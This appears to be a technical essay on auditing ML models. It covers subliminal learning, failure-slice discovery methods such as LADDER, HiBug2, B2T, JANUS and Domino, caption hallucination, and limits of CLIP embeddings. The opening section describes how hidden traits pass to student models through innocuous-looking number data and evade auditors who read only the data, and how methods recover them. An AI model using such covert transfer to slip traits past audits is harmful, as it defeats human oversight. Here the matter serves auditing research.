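*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) repeats the standard experiment. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything besides numbers and separators, fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining examples, and ask it for its favourite animal. One student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher told to love wolves.

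An auditor who read the training data would see only numbers. Asking the student about animals easily reveals the preference, but the auditor has to think to ask, and ask in the right way. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. A student trained with a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT named wolves 97.9% of the time under that prompt, but 0.9% of the time under a prompt that introduced it as Qwen, the model it actually was. An audit that used the Qwen prompt would have missed the preference.

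Cloud and colleagues attributed the transfer to the models' shared starting weights. If the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did, training it to imitate the teacher on any material, even numbers, tends to move its weights towards the teacher's. They saw no transfer between independently initialised models.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that starting teacher and student from the same model helps a great deal but is not strictly necessary. They used Pythia, a family of small open language models with versions that differ in initial weights and in the order of training data. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. With the same initial weights but a different data order,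 47% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 6.0 points. When both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. In OLMo, another open family, the median gain shrank less, from 9.6 points for the same model to 2.5 when both the initial weights and the training texts differed.

It is unclear how common the effect is in practice. Nief and colleagues studied transfer with LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small add-on instead of all of a model's weights. Transfer was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and vanished when they trained all the weights, so they regard it as a fragile by-product of LoRA. Tang and colleagues did observe transfer when training all the weights. Both results may be correct, since Tang and colleagues used a model with 160 million parameters, while Nief and colleagues mainly used models with 4 and 7 billion.

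A love of wolves is easy to put into words. What seems to defy description is the pattern in the numbers, and Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, show that even this is not quite true. They look for the system prompt s under which the original model would have been most likely to write the data. The average loss for a prompt s is

L(s) = H + D(s)

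H measures the randomness of the teacher's answers and does not depend on s. D(s), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of answers under s differs from the distribution under the teacher's real prompt. It is zero for the real prompt and, under mild conditions, positive for every other prompt. With unlimited data, the prompt with the lowest loss is therefore the one the teacher received, so the numbers contain enough information to recover it.

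Finding that prompt is difficult. Hu and colleagues compared several search methods on numbers generated by teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In one method, GPT-5.4-mini read examples from the data, proposed prompts, saw how well they scored and tried again. This is close to what a language-model auditor does, and it named the right animal in 0 of 20 runs. One of its proposals was that the model had to be "a strict numeric puzzle solver", which fits the appearance of the data but leaves out the animal preference. On average, its final prompts predicted the numbers worse than an empty prompt did.

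The paper's own method, SALVE, named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. It first fits a "soft prompt", a set of vectors used in place of words, and then prompts the same model to repeat its instructions in plain text. It builds the answer sentence by sentence, keeping those that lower the loss. Some rival methods that searched over individual tokens came close to SALVE's loss, but the strings they found were gibberish and did not give the model the preference either.

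Access to the inside of the model that wrote the numbers seems to have made the difference. Even a capable outside reader had no way of knowing what the numbers represented inside that model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes another internal method, which identifies a student model's new trait from the changes in its weights, without needing the training data. Both methods require access to the weights, which an outside auditor of a commercial model often lacks.

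### When the description is a long list

Numbers can pass a teacher model's preference for an animal to a student partly because the teacher uses some numbers slightly more often than it otherwise would. Tang and colleagues counted the first number in each of a biased teacher's 10,000 completions. They then took completions from the unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw from those counts, so the data kept nothing from the teacher except the frequencies. In Pythia, students trained on this data still showed 40% to 92% of the original transfer across four preferences. In OLMo, where the researchers tested only a preference for elephants, the figure was 5% to 36%.

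A table of each number and its frequency would describe this feature completely and accurately, but nobody could tell from it that the teacher liked elephants.

Single units in neural networks often respond to many unrelated things, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) note of language models in *Position*. If an image classifier relies on such a unit, its failures may share an internal cause but have no common theme. Peng and colleagues define a concept as a characteristic that one can describe in natural language, so such a unit does not correspond to any concept by their definition.

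A concept can be unknown to a researcher without being nameless. For example, a researcher may not know beforehand that surprise predicts which headlines people click on, but will recognise the idea as soon as someone mentions it. Tools such as sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into a larger set of simpler features, are good at finding unknown concepts of this sort. Each feature still needs a description, which a language model usually writes.

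Suppose a unit is active on 100 of the 1,000 images in a class, and any of 50 dissimilar conditions activates it, each present in two images. The classifier gets 60% of those 100 images wrong and 2% of the other 900, for 78 errors in total. An audit would miss this failure, which only a list of the 50 conditions could describe, but anyone who could see the unit's activity would find the group at once.

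An auditor that tests one describable property at a time sees only two images per condition. It would find errors on both images for about 18 of the 50 conditions. But if it tried 5,000 other properties that were just as rare, it would find the same for about 30 of them by chance. A minimum slice size would remove the real findings along with the false ones. Even if the auditor reported only the 18 real conditions, the developer would see 18 separate problems and might try to fix them one by one.

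### Evidence the auditor never received

A mammogram does not show the patient's date of birth, so an audit that works from descriptions of the image can at best guess her age. Ghosh and colleagues tested what LADDER could find when given recorded information of this kind, using a classifier that detects cancer in a public set of mammograms. Instead of captions, they gave the language model a list of facts about each image, including the patient's age, whether she had an implant, the viewing angle, the machine and the site. They also included fields from the DICOM header, the block of technical information in a medical image file.

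The language model proposed properties that the correctly classified images shared. Ghosh and colleagues then checked each property against the recorded values, which is a much firmer test than similarity to a sentence. The classifier's accuracy differed by 19.5% between patients aged 70 or over and everyone else, and by 10% between two values of a header field called photometric interpretation.

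This field records whether the lowest pixel values represent white or black. If the software that prepares the images ignored it, some mammograms would reach the classifier with black and white inverted, which could well cause errors. The field might instead matter because it correlates with the type of machine, which could affect the images in other ways. Comparing the two formats within a single machine would help separate these explanations, and the metadata includes the machine identifier needed to do this.

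The gain here came mostly from the records. Once they have named fields, a short program could calculate accuracy for every value of every field, and a gap of 19.5% would be hard to overlook. A language model may be more useful where the records are free text or the failure involves several fields.

Ghosh and colleagues claim, "Whenever a bias can be traced in language, LADDER can detect it". If this means that LADDER succeeds when its text sources clearly single out the failing images, it is close to true by definition. If it means that LADDER can find any bias that somebody could describe, the evidence is against it. "Chest tube" is an ordinary phrase in radiology, yet LADDER did worse with machine-written reports than with real ones.

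An audit can miss even a feature that has a name, such as the camera traces. Digital cameras usually write their make and settings into the image file, but Ramos and colleagues point out that most datasets do not include this information. Captions are unlikely to include it either. LADDER would still retrieve its usual 200 sentences, relevant or not, and the audit would either miss the failure or attribute it to something that happens to correlate with the camera.

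A more defensible claim would be that LADDER can detect a bias if its texts mention the relevant property, the search retrieves those texts, the language model identifies the property, and there is a reliable way to test for it. The metadata experiment met all these conditions because it included the property's name and its true value for every image.

### Why benchmarks undercount these failures

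People who plant a flaw usually start from one they can describe. Sagawa and colleagues chose land and water backgrounds before they made the Waterbirds images. LADDER's medical tests use chest tubes and calcifications, shortcuts researchers already knew about. Li and Xu set out to find attributes nobody had suspected, but they too check their method's answers on datasets with labelled attributes. The animal preferences that SALVE recovers were first written as a sentence in a prompt.

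A benchmark made in this way contains few failures that are hard to describe, so its scores overstate the share of real failures that the auditor finds. Let u be the share of a model's real error slices that the auditor cannot describe, and let d be the share of the remaining slices that it finds. If the auditor finds none of the slices it cannot describe, its true success rate is d(1 − u), but a benchmark without such slices reports d. For example, if d is 90% and u is 30%, the auditor finds 63% of the real error slices but scores 90%. Such a benchmark cannot be used to estimate u, because it leaves out the slices that u counts.

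The scoring method can add to the problem. If a benchmark compares the auditor's words with the words for the planted flaw, an auditor that finds the right images but cannot describe the flaw gets no credit. Precision@10, which Ghosh and colleagues use to compare LADDER with its rivals, is fairer because it counts how many of the ten top-ranked images in a reported slice belong to the planted slice. But somebody still has to label the planted slice, and the labels normally come from a named attribute.

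The builders of a test can plant flaws that do not have this weakness. Using the method of Ramos and colleagues, they could save 95% of the waterbirds in a training set at one level of JPEG compression and 95% of the landbirds at another, close enough that people see no difference. They would know the answer, but no caption would contain it. To plant a visible feature without a name, they could pick an arbitrary direction in a generative model's latent space and make it correlate with the label. They could use fifty arbitrary conditions to create a failure that needs a long list to describe, and delete a column from the metadata to create one that depends on missing evidence.

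## When does a hallucinated detail become a false failure hypothesis?

Captioners also hallucinate, inventing either a whole object, such as a surfboard on an empty beach, or only an attribute, such as the colour of a car. The harm to an audit depends less on how often they do this than on whether they do it more often on images that the audited model gets wrong.

### Why captioners invent things

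Captioners hallucinate objects partly because of what tends to appear together in their training data. If most training photographs of desks also show a computer, a captioner can learn to write "computer" whenever it recognises a desk. Language alone has a similar effect, which researchers call a language prior. Captioners write one word at a time, and after "a man at a desk in front of a", the word "computer" is likely whatever the picture shows. Both effects presumably cause the most errors when the object is small, dark or blurred, because the picture then gives the captioner little information.

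In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested models on deliberately harder inputs, a technique known in software testing as fuzzing. They added distracting backgrounds to pictures, changed the visual style or lowered the quality, and padded and complicated the questions. GPT-5.2 gave hallucinated answers to about 28% of the original questions and 34% of the altered ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, the rate rose from 29.8% to 36.5%. Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered that one picture contained no car, but claimed there was one after a set of changes that included a new visual style.

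According to Zhou and colleagues, noisy or restyled pictures lead models to report objects that fit the style, while complicated questions lead them to follow the wording and ignore the picture. An auditor normally gives its captioner the same instructions for every image, so only the pictures' effect could differ between images the audited model gets right and those it gets wrong. The experiment doesn't show how large that effect is by itself, because the overall rates combine changes to pictures with changes to questions.

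### How researchers count hallucinations

An early measure, CHAIR (2018), searches a caption for the names of objects in the COCO dataset and some synonyms. It counts an object as hallucinated if neither the human captions nor the labelled objects for that image include it. CHAIR can't detect an invented object outside its list, and it can count the colour orange as the fruit. POPE (2023) tests a model with questions about objects that are in the image and others that are not. The answers give a hallucination rate for the model but don't show which word in a particular caption is wrong.

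*ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) replaces CHAIR's list with a language model that extracts the objects from a caption. A text-embedding model then compares each object with those in the human captions and those found by an object detector. An algorithm pairs the caption's objects with these reference objects to maximize total similarity, and each object's score is its similarity to its match. If the picture shows a dog, "wolf" gets a better score than "potato". The caption gets the score of its worst object.

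On COCO captions that experts had checked, ALOHa correctly located a hallucination in 20.3% of the captions that contained one, compared with 6.7% for CHAIR. Some of those captions had a wrong verb or relation, which neither measure was designed to find. On a test with objects beyond COCO's list, ALOHa scored 45.2% and CHAIR 14.4%. CHAIR did better on an older test that swaps one COCO object for another, scoring 79% to ALOHa's 40%, but its list covers every answer in that test.

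ALOHa is hard to use in an audit because it works best with good human captions of the same images, and an auditor that had those would have little need for a captioner. It also ignores objects that the caption hedges, as in "possibly a Frisbee". That is reasonable when scoring captions, but a keyword extractor would still pick up "Frisbee".

For more recent models, Zhou and colleagues built UniHall, a benchmark of 2,170 questions about images. The table shows how often models gave hallucinated answers about whether an object is there, what it looks like and how it relates to other objects.

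| Model | Existence | Attributes | Relations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 14.0% | 21.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.5% | 22.3% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0% | 26.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.0% | 28.6% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 21.5% | 41.6% | 35.5% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 hallucinates more than GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. But on the roughly 1,000 object questions, GPT-5.2 is one percentage point worse than GPT-5.1, a difference that could well be due to chance.

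The rates are probably too high. In a comparison with human judgments, this measure caught about 90% of the answers that people considered hallucinated, but judging by the published scores, people agreed with only about 55% of the answers it flagged. The benchmark's questions are also meant to expose hallucination, and a model that writes a free caption can leave out what it can't make out. Question answering is a closer comparison for an auditor that tags images, because the tagging model has to choose a value for every attribute on the list.

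### Equal and unequal rates of invention

In the formula for captioning errors, p is the share of images with a property, r the rate of real mentions and f the rate of false ones. Suppose that 10% of the images have the property among both the right and the wrong images, so it has nothing to do with the failures. The captioner mentions it in 90% of the images that have it, but f is 2% on the right images and 12% on the wrong ones. The observed rates are then:

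right images: 0.9 × 10% + 2% × 90% = 10.8%

wrong images: 0.9 × 10% + 12% × 90% = 19.8%

The captions of wrong images mention the property nearly twice as often, and an auditor could easily report it as a cause of failure. If f were 12% on all the images, both observed rates would be 19.8%. The captioner would be worse overall, but it would create a false hypothesis only by chance.

When the true rate p is the same in both groups, the observed gap is

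gap = p(r_w − r_c) + (1 − p)(f_w − f_c)

where w stands for wrong images and c for correct ones. With p at 10%, a difference of one point in f has nine times the effect of a difference of one point in r. Rare properties are therefore the most exposed to invention, while for common ones differences in omission matter more. The two can also partly cancel out. If the captioner overlooked the property more often on the wrong images, so that r fell to 0.6 there, the gap in the example would shrink from 9 points to 6.

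More data makes this kind of false finding look more certain. With 100 images in each group, a 9-point gap is about 1.8 times its standard error, and a careful analyst might dismiss it as luck. With 1,000 in each group, it is 5.6 times its standard error.

Looking at the pictures would quickly expose the problem. Among 200 wrong images, about 40 captions would mention the property, but a person would find it in only about 18 of those 40 pictures.

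B2T partly guards against hallucinated details because its final step uses CLIP to compare how well a word matches the misclassified and correctly classified images. If the captioner invented a surfboard, the word "surfboard" should match the misclassified images no better than the correctly classified ones, unless CLIP also responds to whatever misled the captioner.

### Can wrong tags create an error slice?

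HiBug2 calculates accuracy directly from the tags that a GPT model assigns. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some tags will be wrong, but argue that this is unlikely to affect which slices the method finds, because a few mistagged images do not usually change a slice's average performance. At worst, they say, the slice becomes slightly less coherent. They also report few problems with correctness in their experiments. Their automatic checks confirm that each tag is on the permitted list for its attribute, but a permitted tag can still be wrong for the image.

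The argument works if wrong tags are equally common on images the audited model gets right and images it gets wrong, because the mistagged images then only pull the slice's accuracy towards the average.

It is less convincing when the rates differ. Suppose there are 1,000 images, the audited model gets 80% right both with and without the property, and the tagging rates are the same as in the example above. The result then depends on how common the property is.

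| Images with the property | Images with the tag | Accuracy on tagged images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 126 | 69% |
| 10 | 49 | 47% |

In their experiments, Chen and colleagues count a slice as an error slice if its accuracy is 20 points below the overall figure, which here means 60%. Accuracy for the common property stays above 60%, but accuracy for the rare one falls well below it, so the rare property becomes a false hypothesis. This happens even though the rare property's tag is correct for about 96% of the images, which most people would consider good tagging.

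In smaller slices, even fewer tagging mistakes can create a false failure hypothesis. HiBug2 keeps slices with as few as ten images. If the model classifies eight of ten images correctly, adding four wrongly tagged images that it misclassifies lowers the slice's accuracy from 80% to 57% (8 of 14). The slices in the paper's main experiments also combine three attributes. If each tag is right 96% of the time and the mistakes are independent, all three tags are right on 88% of images.

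So the claim seems reasonable for large slices but doubtful for small ones, and searching through combinations of attributes produces many small slices.

### The cat in the bathroom

Invented details are difficult to filter out later, when a language model reads all the captions together. An experiment in *IC3* by Chan, Myers and colleagues (2023) shows why. They took ten captions of the same image from an ordinary captioner and had GPT-3 merge them into one sentence without access to the image. They told GPT-3 that the captions came from different people who might be wrong, and asked it to point out when it was unsure.

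For one photograph of a bathroom, three of the ten captions mentioned a cat that wasn't there. GPT-3's merged caption described the toilet, sink and counter and added that "there may be a cat present". GPT-3 had no way to check, so it could do little more than mention the cat with a hedge. Chan and colleagues note that the hedge doesn't always appear. They also describe a related failure where half the captions mention a dog, half mention a cat, and the language model concludes that the picture contains both.

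If the language model had followed a stricter rule and kept only details that appeared in at least four of the ten captions, it would have dropped the cat. It would also have dropped almost any real detail that the captioner mentions only one time in ten. If the captions were independent, such a detail would appear in four or more of them for only about 1% of images. Captioners omit a lot, so an auditor shouldn't discard everything that only a minority of captions mention.

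Pooling captions improves coverage. With BLIP as the captioner, the share of nouns from the human captions that also appeared in the machine caption rose from 27% to 35%. But an invented object is also more likely to appear somewhere in ten captions than in one.

LADDER has the same weakness when GPT-4o reads the retrieved sentences without the images. If the audited model often failed on images of dim bathrooms, and the captioner often gave those images captions that mentioned nonexistent cats, GPT-4o might well propose that the model fails when there is a cat. LADDER would then compare that hypothesis with the images, but this might not eliminate it.

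Chan and colleagues thought that a summariser able to see the image would largely solve the problem, but they knew of no suitable model in 2023. Such models now exist, and an auditor could probably remove many invented details by asking one whether the cat is really there. But GPT-5 still hallucinated on 14% of UniHall's questions about whether an object exists. If those mistakes are also concentrated on dim pictures, the check would be least reliable on the pictures for which the auditor most needs it.

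### A wrong name for a real slice

An invented detail can still lead an auditor to the right images. In *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, Kim and colleagues used B2T to examine an ImageNet classifier on Dollar Street. The top keyword for misclassified wardrobes was "cave". One photograph, from a Tanzanian household with an income of $32 a month, was captioned "the cave is full of surprises", and the classifier had labelled the wardrobe a poncho. The researchers explain that wardrobes in low-income countries often stand in dark places that resemble caves.

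The hypothesis "The classifier fails on wardrobes in caves" is false. But the keyword "cave" seems to pick out a real error slice, because the classifier got none of the "cave" images right, compared with 60.7% of all wardrobes. The slice may be tiny, since the keywords "man" and "sleeps" also have an accuracy of exactly 0%. The broader pattern of poor accuracy on objects from low-income countries is better supported, because Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies that found it.

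The keyword "hole" for squat toilets is a milder case. The classifier labelled one of these toilets a wheelbarrow. "Hole" is arguably a true description, but it doesn't show that the problem is a certain design of toilet.

A false name and a false slice need different checks, and a better name doesn't help if the slice is false. A developer can check whether a slice is real by collecting more images of the same kind and measuring the model's accuracy on them, but someone has to look at the images to check whether the name is right. A developer who trusts the name "cave" might collect pictures of caves and fix nothing, even though the images B2T found were useful.

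A wrong name can also make an auditor discard a real slice. CLIP gave "cave" a score of 1.83 but "hole" only 0.65. The threshold of 1.0 that Kim and colleagues use on other datasets would have dropped "hole".

Waterbirds may contain another example. The full list of keywords for misclassified landbirds includes "surfer", with a high score of 2.73, and "kite", with 0.67. Some of the ocean backgrounds may really contain surfers. But the birds are pasted in, and a captioner could easily mistake a bird above the waves for a kite, or add a surfer because surfers often appear in pictures of waves. CLIP might then score "surfer" highly because the word fits pictures of the sea. Either way, the keyword leads to landbirds on water, which is the right slice.

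Such words are worth investigating before they are discarded. If a captioner really does invent a detail more often on the images the model got wrong, those images must differ from the others in some way that affects the captioner. For the wardrobes, the difference was probably darkness. The reported hypothesis is false, but the difference that led to it may be a real cause of the failures.

### Patterns that arise by chance

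Some false hypotheses arise by chance alone. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on every kind of image, and an auditor tests 10,000 slices of ten images each. About 330 of those slices will have an accuracy below 60%, even if every caption and tag is correct.

Chen and colleagues tested HiBug2 on images of five kinds of bear, 850 of each, and found 1,086 error slices for one classifier. Some of these, especially the smallest, could be chance patterns. The researchers say that results from larger slices are more likely to hold on new data.

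Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, present JANUS, a check for such patterns. They applied it to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but it would also work with image tags. JANUS starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties and splits the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, it calculates the difference between the model's error rates on discovery examples with and without the property.

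JANUS then shuffles the yes/no labels among the examples to create decoys, which have the same group sizes as the real properties but no genuine link to the errors. For any threshold on the size of the gap, it estimates what share of the selected properties are there by chance:

estimated false share = (L / K) × D / R

L is the number of real properties and K the number of decoys. R and D are how many of each have gaps that reach the threshold. For example, if 6 of 10 real properties and 4 of 200 decoys reach it, the estimated false share is about 3%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this share at or below 10%. A property that passes must then show a gap of at least 10 points in the same direction on the holdout set.

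In a test with a built-in difficulty, the language model had to find codes in 160 documents full of tables. It made errors on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five more, four of which were combinations that included the long chain. It confirmed no patterns on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2.

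A separate analysis of LongBench v2 shows that the discovery set alone can be very misleading. Of 34 candidate properties, 20 had a gap of at least 10 points on that set. Only one of them beat the decoys, and its gap shrank from 36 points to 5 on the holdout set.

Repantis and colleagues also measured how often JANUS reports a pattern when none exists, and how often it confirms a single real pattern in simulated audits of the same size.

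| Audit | Examples | Properties | At least one false report | Confirms a real 5-point gap | Real 10-point gap | Real 15-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tables of codes | 160 | 10 | 3.3% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 7 | 2.6% | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 41 | 8.5% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% |

These chances of finding a real failure are very low. To be confirmed about 80% of the time, a pattern would need a gap of 36 to 37 points in the first two audits and 46 to 47 points in the third. On LongBench, an audit of this kind is more likely to report something false when there is nothing to find than to confirm a real gap of 10 points. The empty results on the public benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that the model has no moderate weaknesses there, as Repantis and colleagues point out.

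The decoys don't seem better than ordinary statistics either. With the same holdout check, a standard correction for testing many candidates (Benjamini–Hochberg) gave false reports in only 1.4% to 1.6% of audits. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced JANUS's false reports on LongBench v2 from 8.4% to 3.7%. The low power is harder to fix and mostly requires more examples.

More examples would not protect the audit against hallucinated tags. In the earlier example with 1,000 images, where 10% had the harmless property, the model's error rate is 31% on images with the tag and 18% on the rest, a gap of 13 points. An audit as small as those in the table would rarely report that gap, and a much larger one usually would, whether the gap came from a real failure or from hallucinated tags. Shuffling and holdout checks would not expose the hallucination, because they test whether the tags are linked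 to the errors, and these tags are. Someone still has to check the tagged images to see whether the property is there.

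## Can image-text embeddings represent failures that depend on combinations?

Many auditors use an image-text embedding such as CLIP for the final check, to score how well a sentence fits a picture. This has a fair chance of working for a single property such as bamboo. But some failures depend on how the parts of a picture combine. For example, a classifier might fail when a yellow box is to the right of a red one but succeed when they are swapped. The words "yellow", "red" and "box" fit both cases equally well.

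Attributes cause the same difficulty, because "a red cube and a blue ball" contains the same words as "a blue cube and a red ball". Researchers call the link between an attribute and its object "binding".

### Why CLIP's training hardly rewards word order

In training, CLIP has to pick out each image's own caption from all the captions in the batch. The loss for image i is

loss(i) = −log( exp(s(i, i) / T) / Σ exp(s(i, j) / T) )

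where s(i, j) is the similarity between image i and caption j, the sum runs over every caption in the batch, and T sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The loss approaches zero once the right caption scores clearly above the others. If the others describe a wedding cake, a tram and a bowl of soup, the words "yellow", "red" and "box" are enough to pick out the picture of the boxes. Their order matters only if the same batch contains the reversed caption.

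By a rough calculation, the incentive to learn word order is weak. Suppose an encoder ignores word order but is otherwise perfect. When a batch contains both a caption and its reverse, the two tie, the encoder gives each a probability of one half, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If this happens for a share q of the pairs, ignoring word order adds about 0.69q to the average loss.

Kamath and colleagues estimated that 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B state a spatial relation. Even if every such caption appeared in the same training batch as its reverse, failing to tell the two apart would add only about 0.0007 to the average loss. Guessing at random among 1,000 captions gives a loss of 6.9. An encoder can therefore reach a very low training loss without learning which of two objects is on the left.

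Developers could raise q by adding reversed captions, but many of these read oddly. A model could learn to reject "a table sitting on a cat" from the text alone.

### Two boxes, one vector

Suppose an embedding is purely additive, meaning that the vector for a sentence is the sum of the vectors for its words. Then

yellow + box + left of + red + box = red + box + left of + yellow + box

and the two sentences get the same score on every image. An audit that relies on such an embedding would reject a correct hypothesis about the boxes. B2T, which scores a phrase by how much better it fits the wrong images than the correct ones, would give the true description the same score as its opposite. If the pictures differ only in arrangement and the image side is additive too, that score is 0. More data doesn't help.

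This result assumes that each word contributes the same vector wherever it stands. CLIP's text encoder takes account of word positions, so its vectors for the two sentences will normally differ. But the images have to differ in a matching way. Let i₁ and t₁ be the vectors for one arrangement and its caption, and i₂ and t₂ those for the reverse. Adding the two correct similarities and subtracting the two wrong ones gives

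(i₁·t₁ + i₂·t₂) − (i₁·t₂ + i₂·t₁) = (i₁ − i₂)·(t₁ − t₂)

This has to be positive for both images to match their own captions. The only assumption is that similarity is a dot product, as cosine similarity is for vectors of length 1. The right-hand side can be zero even when all four vectors are different, because swapping the boxes may shift the image vector in a direction perpendicular to the shift in the text vector. Comparing the vectors would then not reveal the arrangement, even though each encoder had recorded it.

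An auditing method could therefore group the right images and still be unable to name them. Clustering might separate the two arrangements because it compares images with each other, but naming requires comparing images with text, which here could be no more accurate than guessing.

The algebra doesn't determine how large the effect is in any real model. An auditor's developers could measure it by checking how often the right-hand side is clearly positive across a few hundred mirrored drawings.

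An embedding could in principle avoid the problem by giving each combination, such as "yellow thing on the left", its own direction. With 20 colours, 9 positions and 1,000 kinds of object, that would take 180,000 directions, compared with 1,029 for the separate properties. Vectors with a few hundred dimensions can hold more directions than they have dimensions if the directions may overlap slightly, but learning them would do little to reduce the training loss.

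### "No tube" and "both at once"

Negation fails in an additive embedding for a related reason. The embedding can't apply "no" only to the word that follows it. For "no tube" to match X-rays without a tube better than X-rays with one, the vector for "no" has to lower the score of an X-ray showing a tube by more than the vector for "tube" raises it. But "no pacemaker" contains the same "no", so that phrase would also lower the scores of X-rays showing tubes. An encoder that isn't additive could do better, but its training captions rarely contain negation.

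Combinations of two properties cause the opposite error. In an additive embedding, and ignoring the rescaling of vectors to length 1, B2T's score for a compound phrase is just a sum:

score("cat in a dim room") = score("cat") + score("dim room")

Suppose one classifier fails on cats and, separately, on dim rooms, while another fails only on cats in dim rooms. The phrase "cats in dim rooms" scores well for both. If its two parts have similar scores, it also scores higher than either part alone, even after rescaling. The audit would then wrongly report that the first classifier fails only when both conditions are present. Telling the two classifiers apart requires the error rate in each of four groups: cats in dim rooms, cats elsewhere, dim rooms without cats, and neither.

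### How Domino forms its groups

Domino, one of the methods that cluster images before describing them, has been a common point of comparison for later auditors. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, use what they call an error-aware mixture model. It treats every validation image as a member of one of several hidden groups. Each group has a typical region of CLIP's space (a bell-shaped cloud with a centre and a spread), a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. Domino looks for the groups that make the observed data most probable, by maximising

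Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ its true label, ŷᵢ the audited model's prediction and P(j) the share of images in group j. The formula assumes that the embedding, label and prediction are independent within each group. Fitting alternates between estimating how likely each image is to belong to each group and recalculating the groups from those estimates.

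The exponent γ controls how much the labels and predictions count relative to the image's appearance. Without it, they would count for very little. Domino usually reduces its embeddings to 128 dimensions. If the centres of two groups are half a standard deviation apart along each dimension, the position of an image at the centre of the first group favours that group by a factor of about nine million. A model prediction typical of the second group (90% against 10%) favours the second group by a factor of only nine. With γ at 10, the value used in the experiments, that nine is raised to the tenth power, which is about 3.5 billion, and the image joins the second group.

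A high γ produces groups with many errors that may have little in common, while a low γ produces groups of similar examples on which the model may perform well. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to adjust γ as they explore, so the person running the audit still has to use some judgment.

Domino fits 25 groups and returns those in which the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of labels. If 90% of the images in a group show cars but the model predicts a car in only 30% of them, the group ranks high. A group with equal numbers of missed cars and false detections would show no difference, because the two kinds of error cancel. To make such groups less likely, Domino starts each group almost entirely from images with one combination of label and prediction, such as cars that the model missed.

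### How Domino names a group

Domino averages the embeddings in a group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and looks for the phrase that best fits the result:

name = the phrase t with the largest t·(average of group − average of class)

The subtraction removes what every member of the class shares, so that a group of unusual cars doesn't simply get the name "car".

Domino can describe failures only with phrases from a list. For ImageNet, the list combines "a photo of" with each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. None of these phrases can describe a yellow box to the left of a red one, even if the embedding can represent that arrangement. For CelebA, a language model filled the blanks in about thirty templates, such as "a photo of a [blank] woman", to make 100,000 phrases. The researchers kept the 10,000 most probable under the model, which presumably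 removed many of the odder combinations. For X-rays, the list contained about 160,000 texts from physicians' reports.

Filling in templates automatically may also explain nonsense such as "a photo of setup by banana". A search for the highest score always returns a phrase, even when none fits.

Averaging can also lose combinations. In an additive embedding, a group's average depends on how common each property is but not on which properties occur together. For example, a group of pictures that is half red cars at night and half blue cars by day has the same average as one that is half red cars by day and half blue cars at night.

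### What Domino found

To evaluate Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases, each with a dataset, a trained model and at least one known error slice. Of these, 984 used ordinary photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. The known slices were rare kinds of object, groups with many wrong labels, or groups in which a spurious correlation did not hold. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

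On the photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues also checked whether Domino's descriptions included the exact name of the slice or a dictionary synonym.

| Type of slice | Right name ranked first | Right name in the top ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Broken correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Wrong labels | 39.0% | 48.7% |

The paper's abstract gives an overall rate of 35% for exact names, but these figures average about 39% when weighted by the number of cases. At either rate, the first description is wrong more than half the time.

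An audit that missed a slice in this test may still have been useful. The trained models may have had other weaknesses that nobody had labelled, and Domino may have reported those instead.

The results also don't show that CLIP can represent combinations, although one example seems at first to do so. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues trained a classifier to detect neckties in CelebA photographs chosen so that people with neckties usually also wore glasses. The classifier was right for 99.1% of all people without a necktie, but for only 51.9% of those without a necktie who wore glasses. (The printed code seems to calculate the error rate for the second figure, in which case the classifier was right for about 48%.) Domino's top ten images all showed people with glasses and no necktie, and its descriptions fitted.

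"Glasses but no necktie" combines two attributes, one of them negated, but CLIP only had to recognise glasses. Domino already had the label "no necktie" for every image, and its naming step subtracts the average of that class. In most of the benchmark's broken correlations, the label likewise supplies one half of the combination.

For such slices, even the mixture model may be unnecessary. A baseline that grouped images by true label and prediction did better than Domino on broken correlations in ordinary photographs. In the necktie example, one of its groups would be everyone the classifier wrongly labelled as wearing a tie, mostly people with glasses. Domino did clearly better on rare and mislabelled slices, where on average 6.4 of its top ten images belonged to the right slice, about twice as many as for the next-best method.

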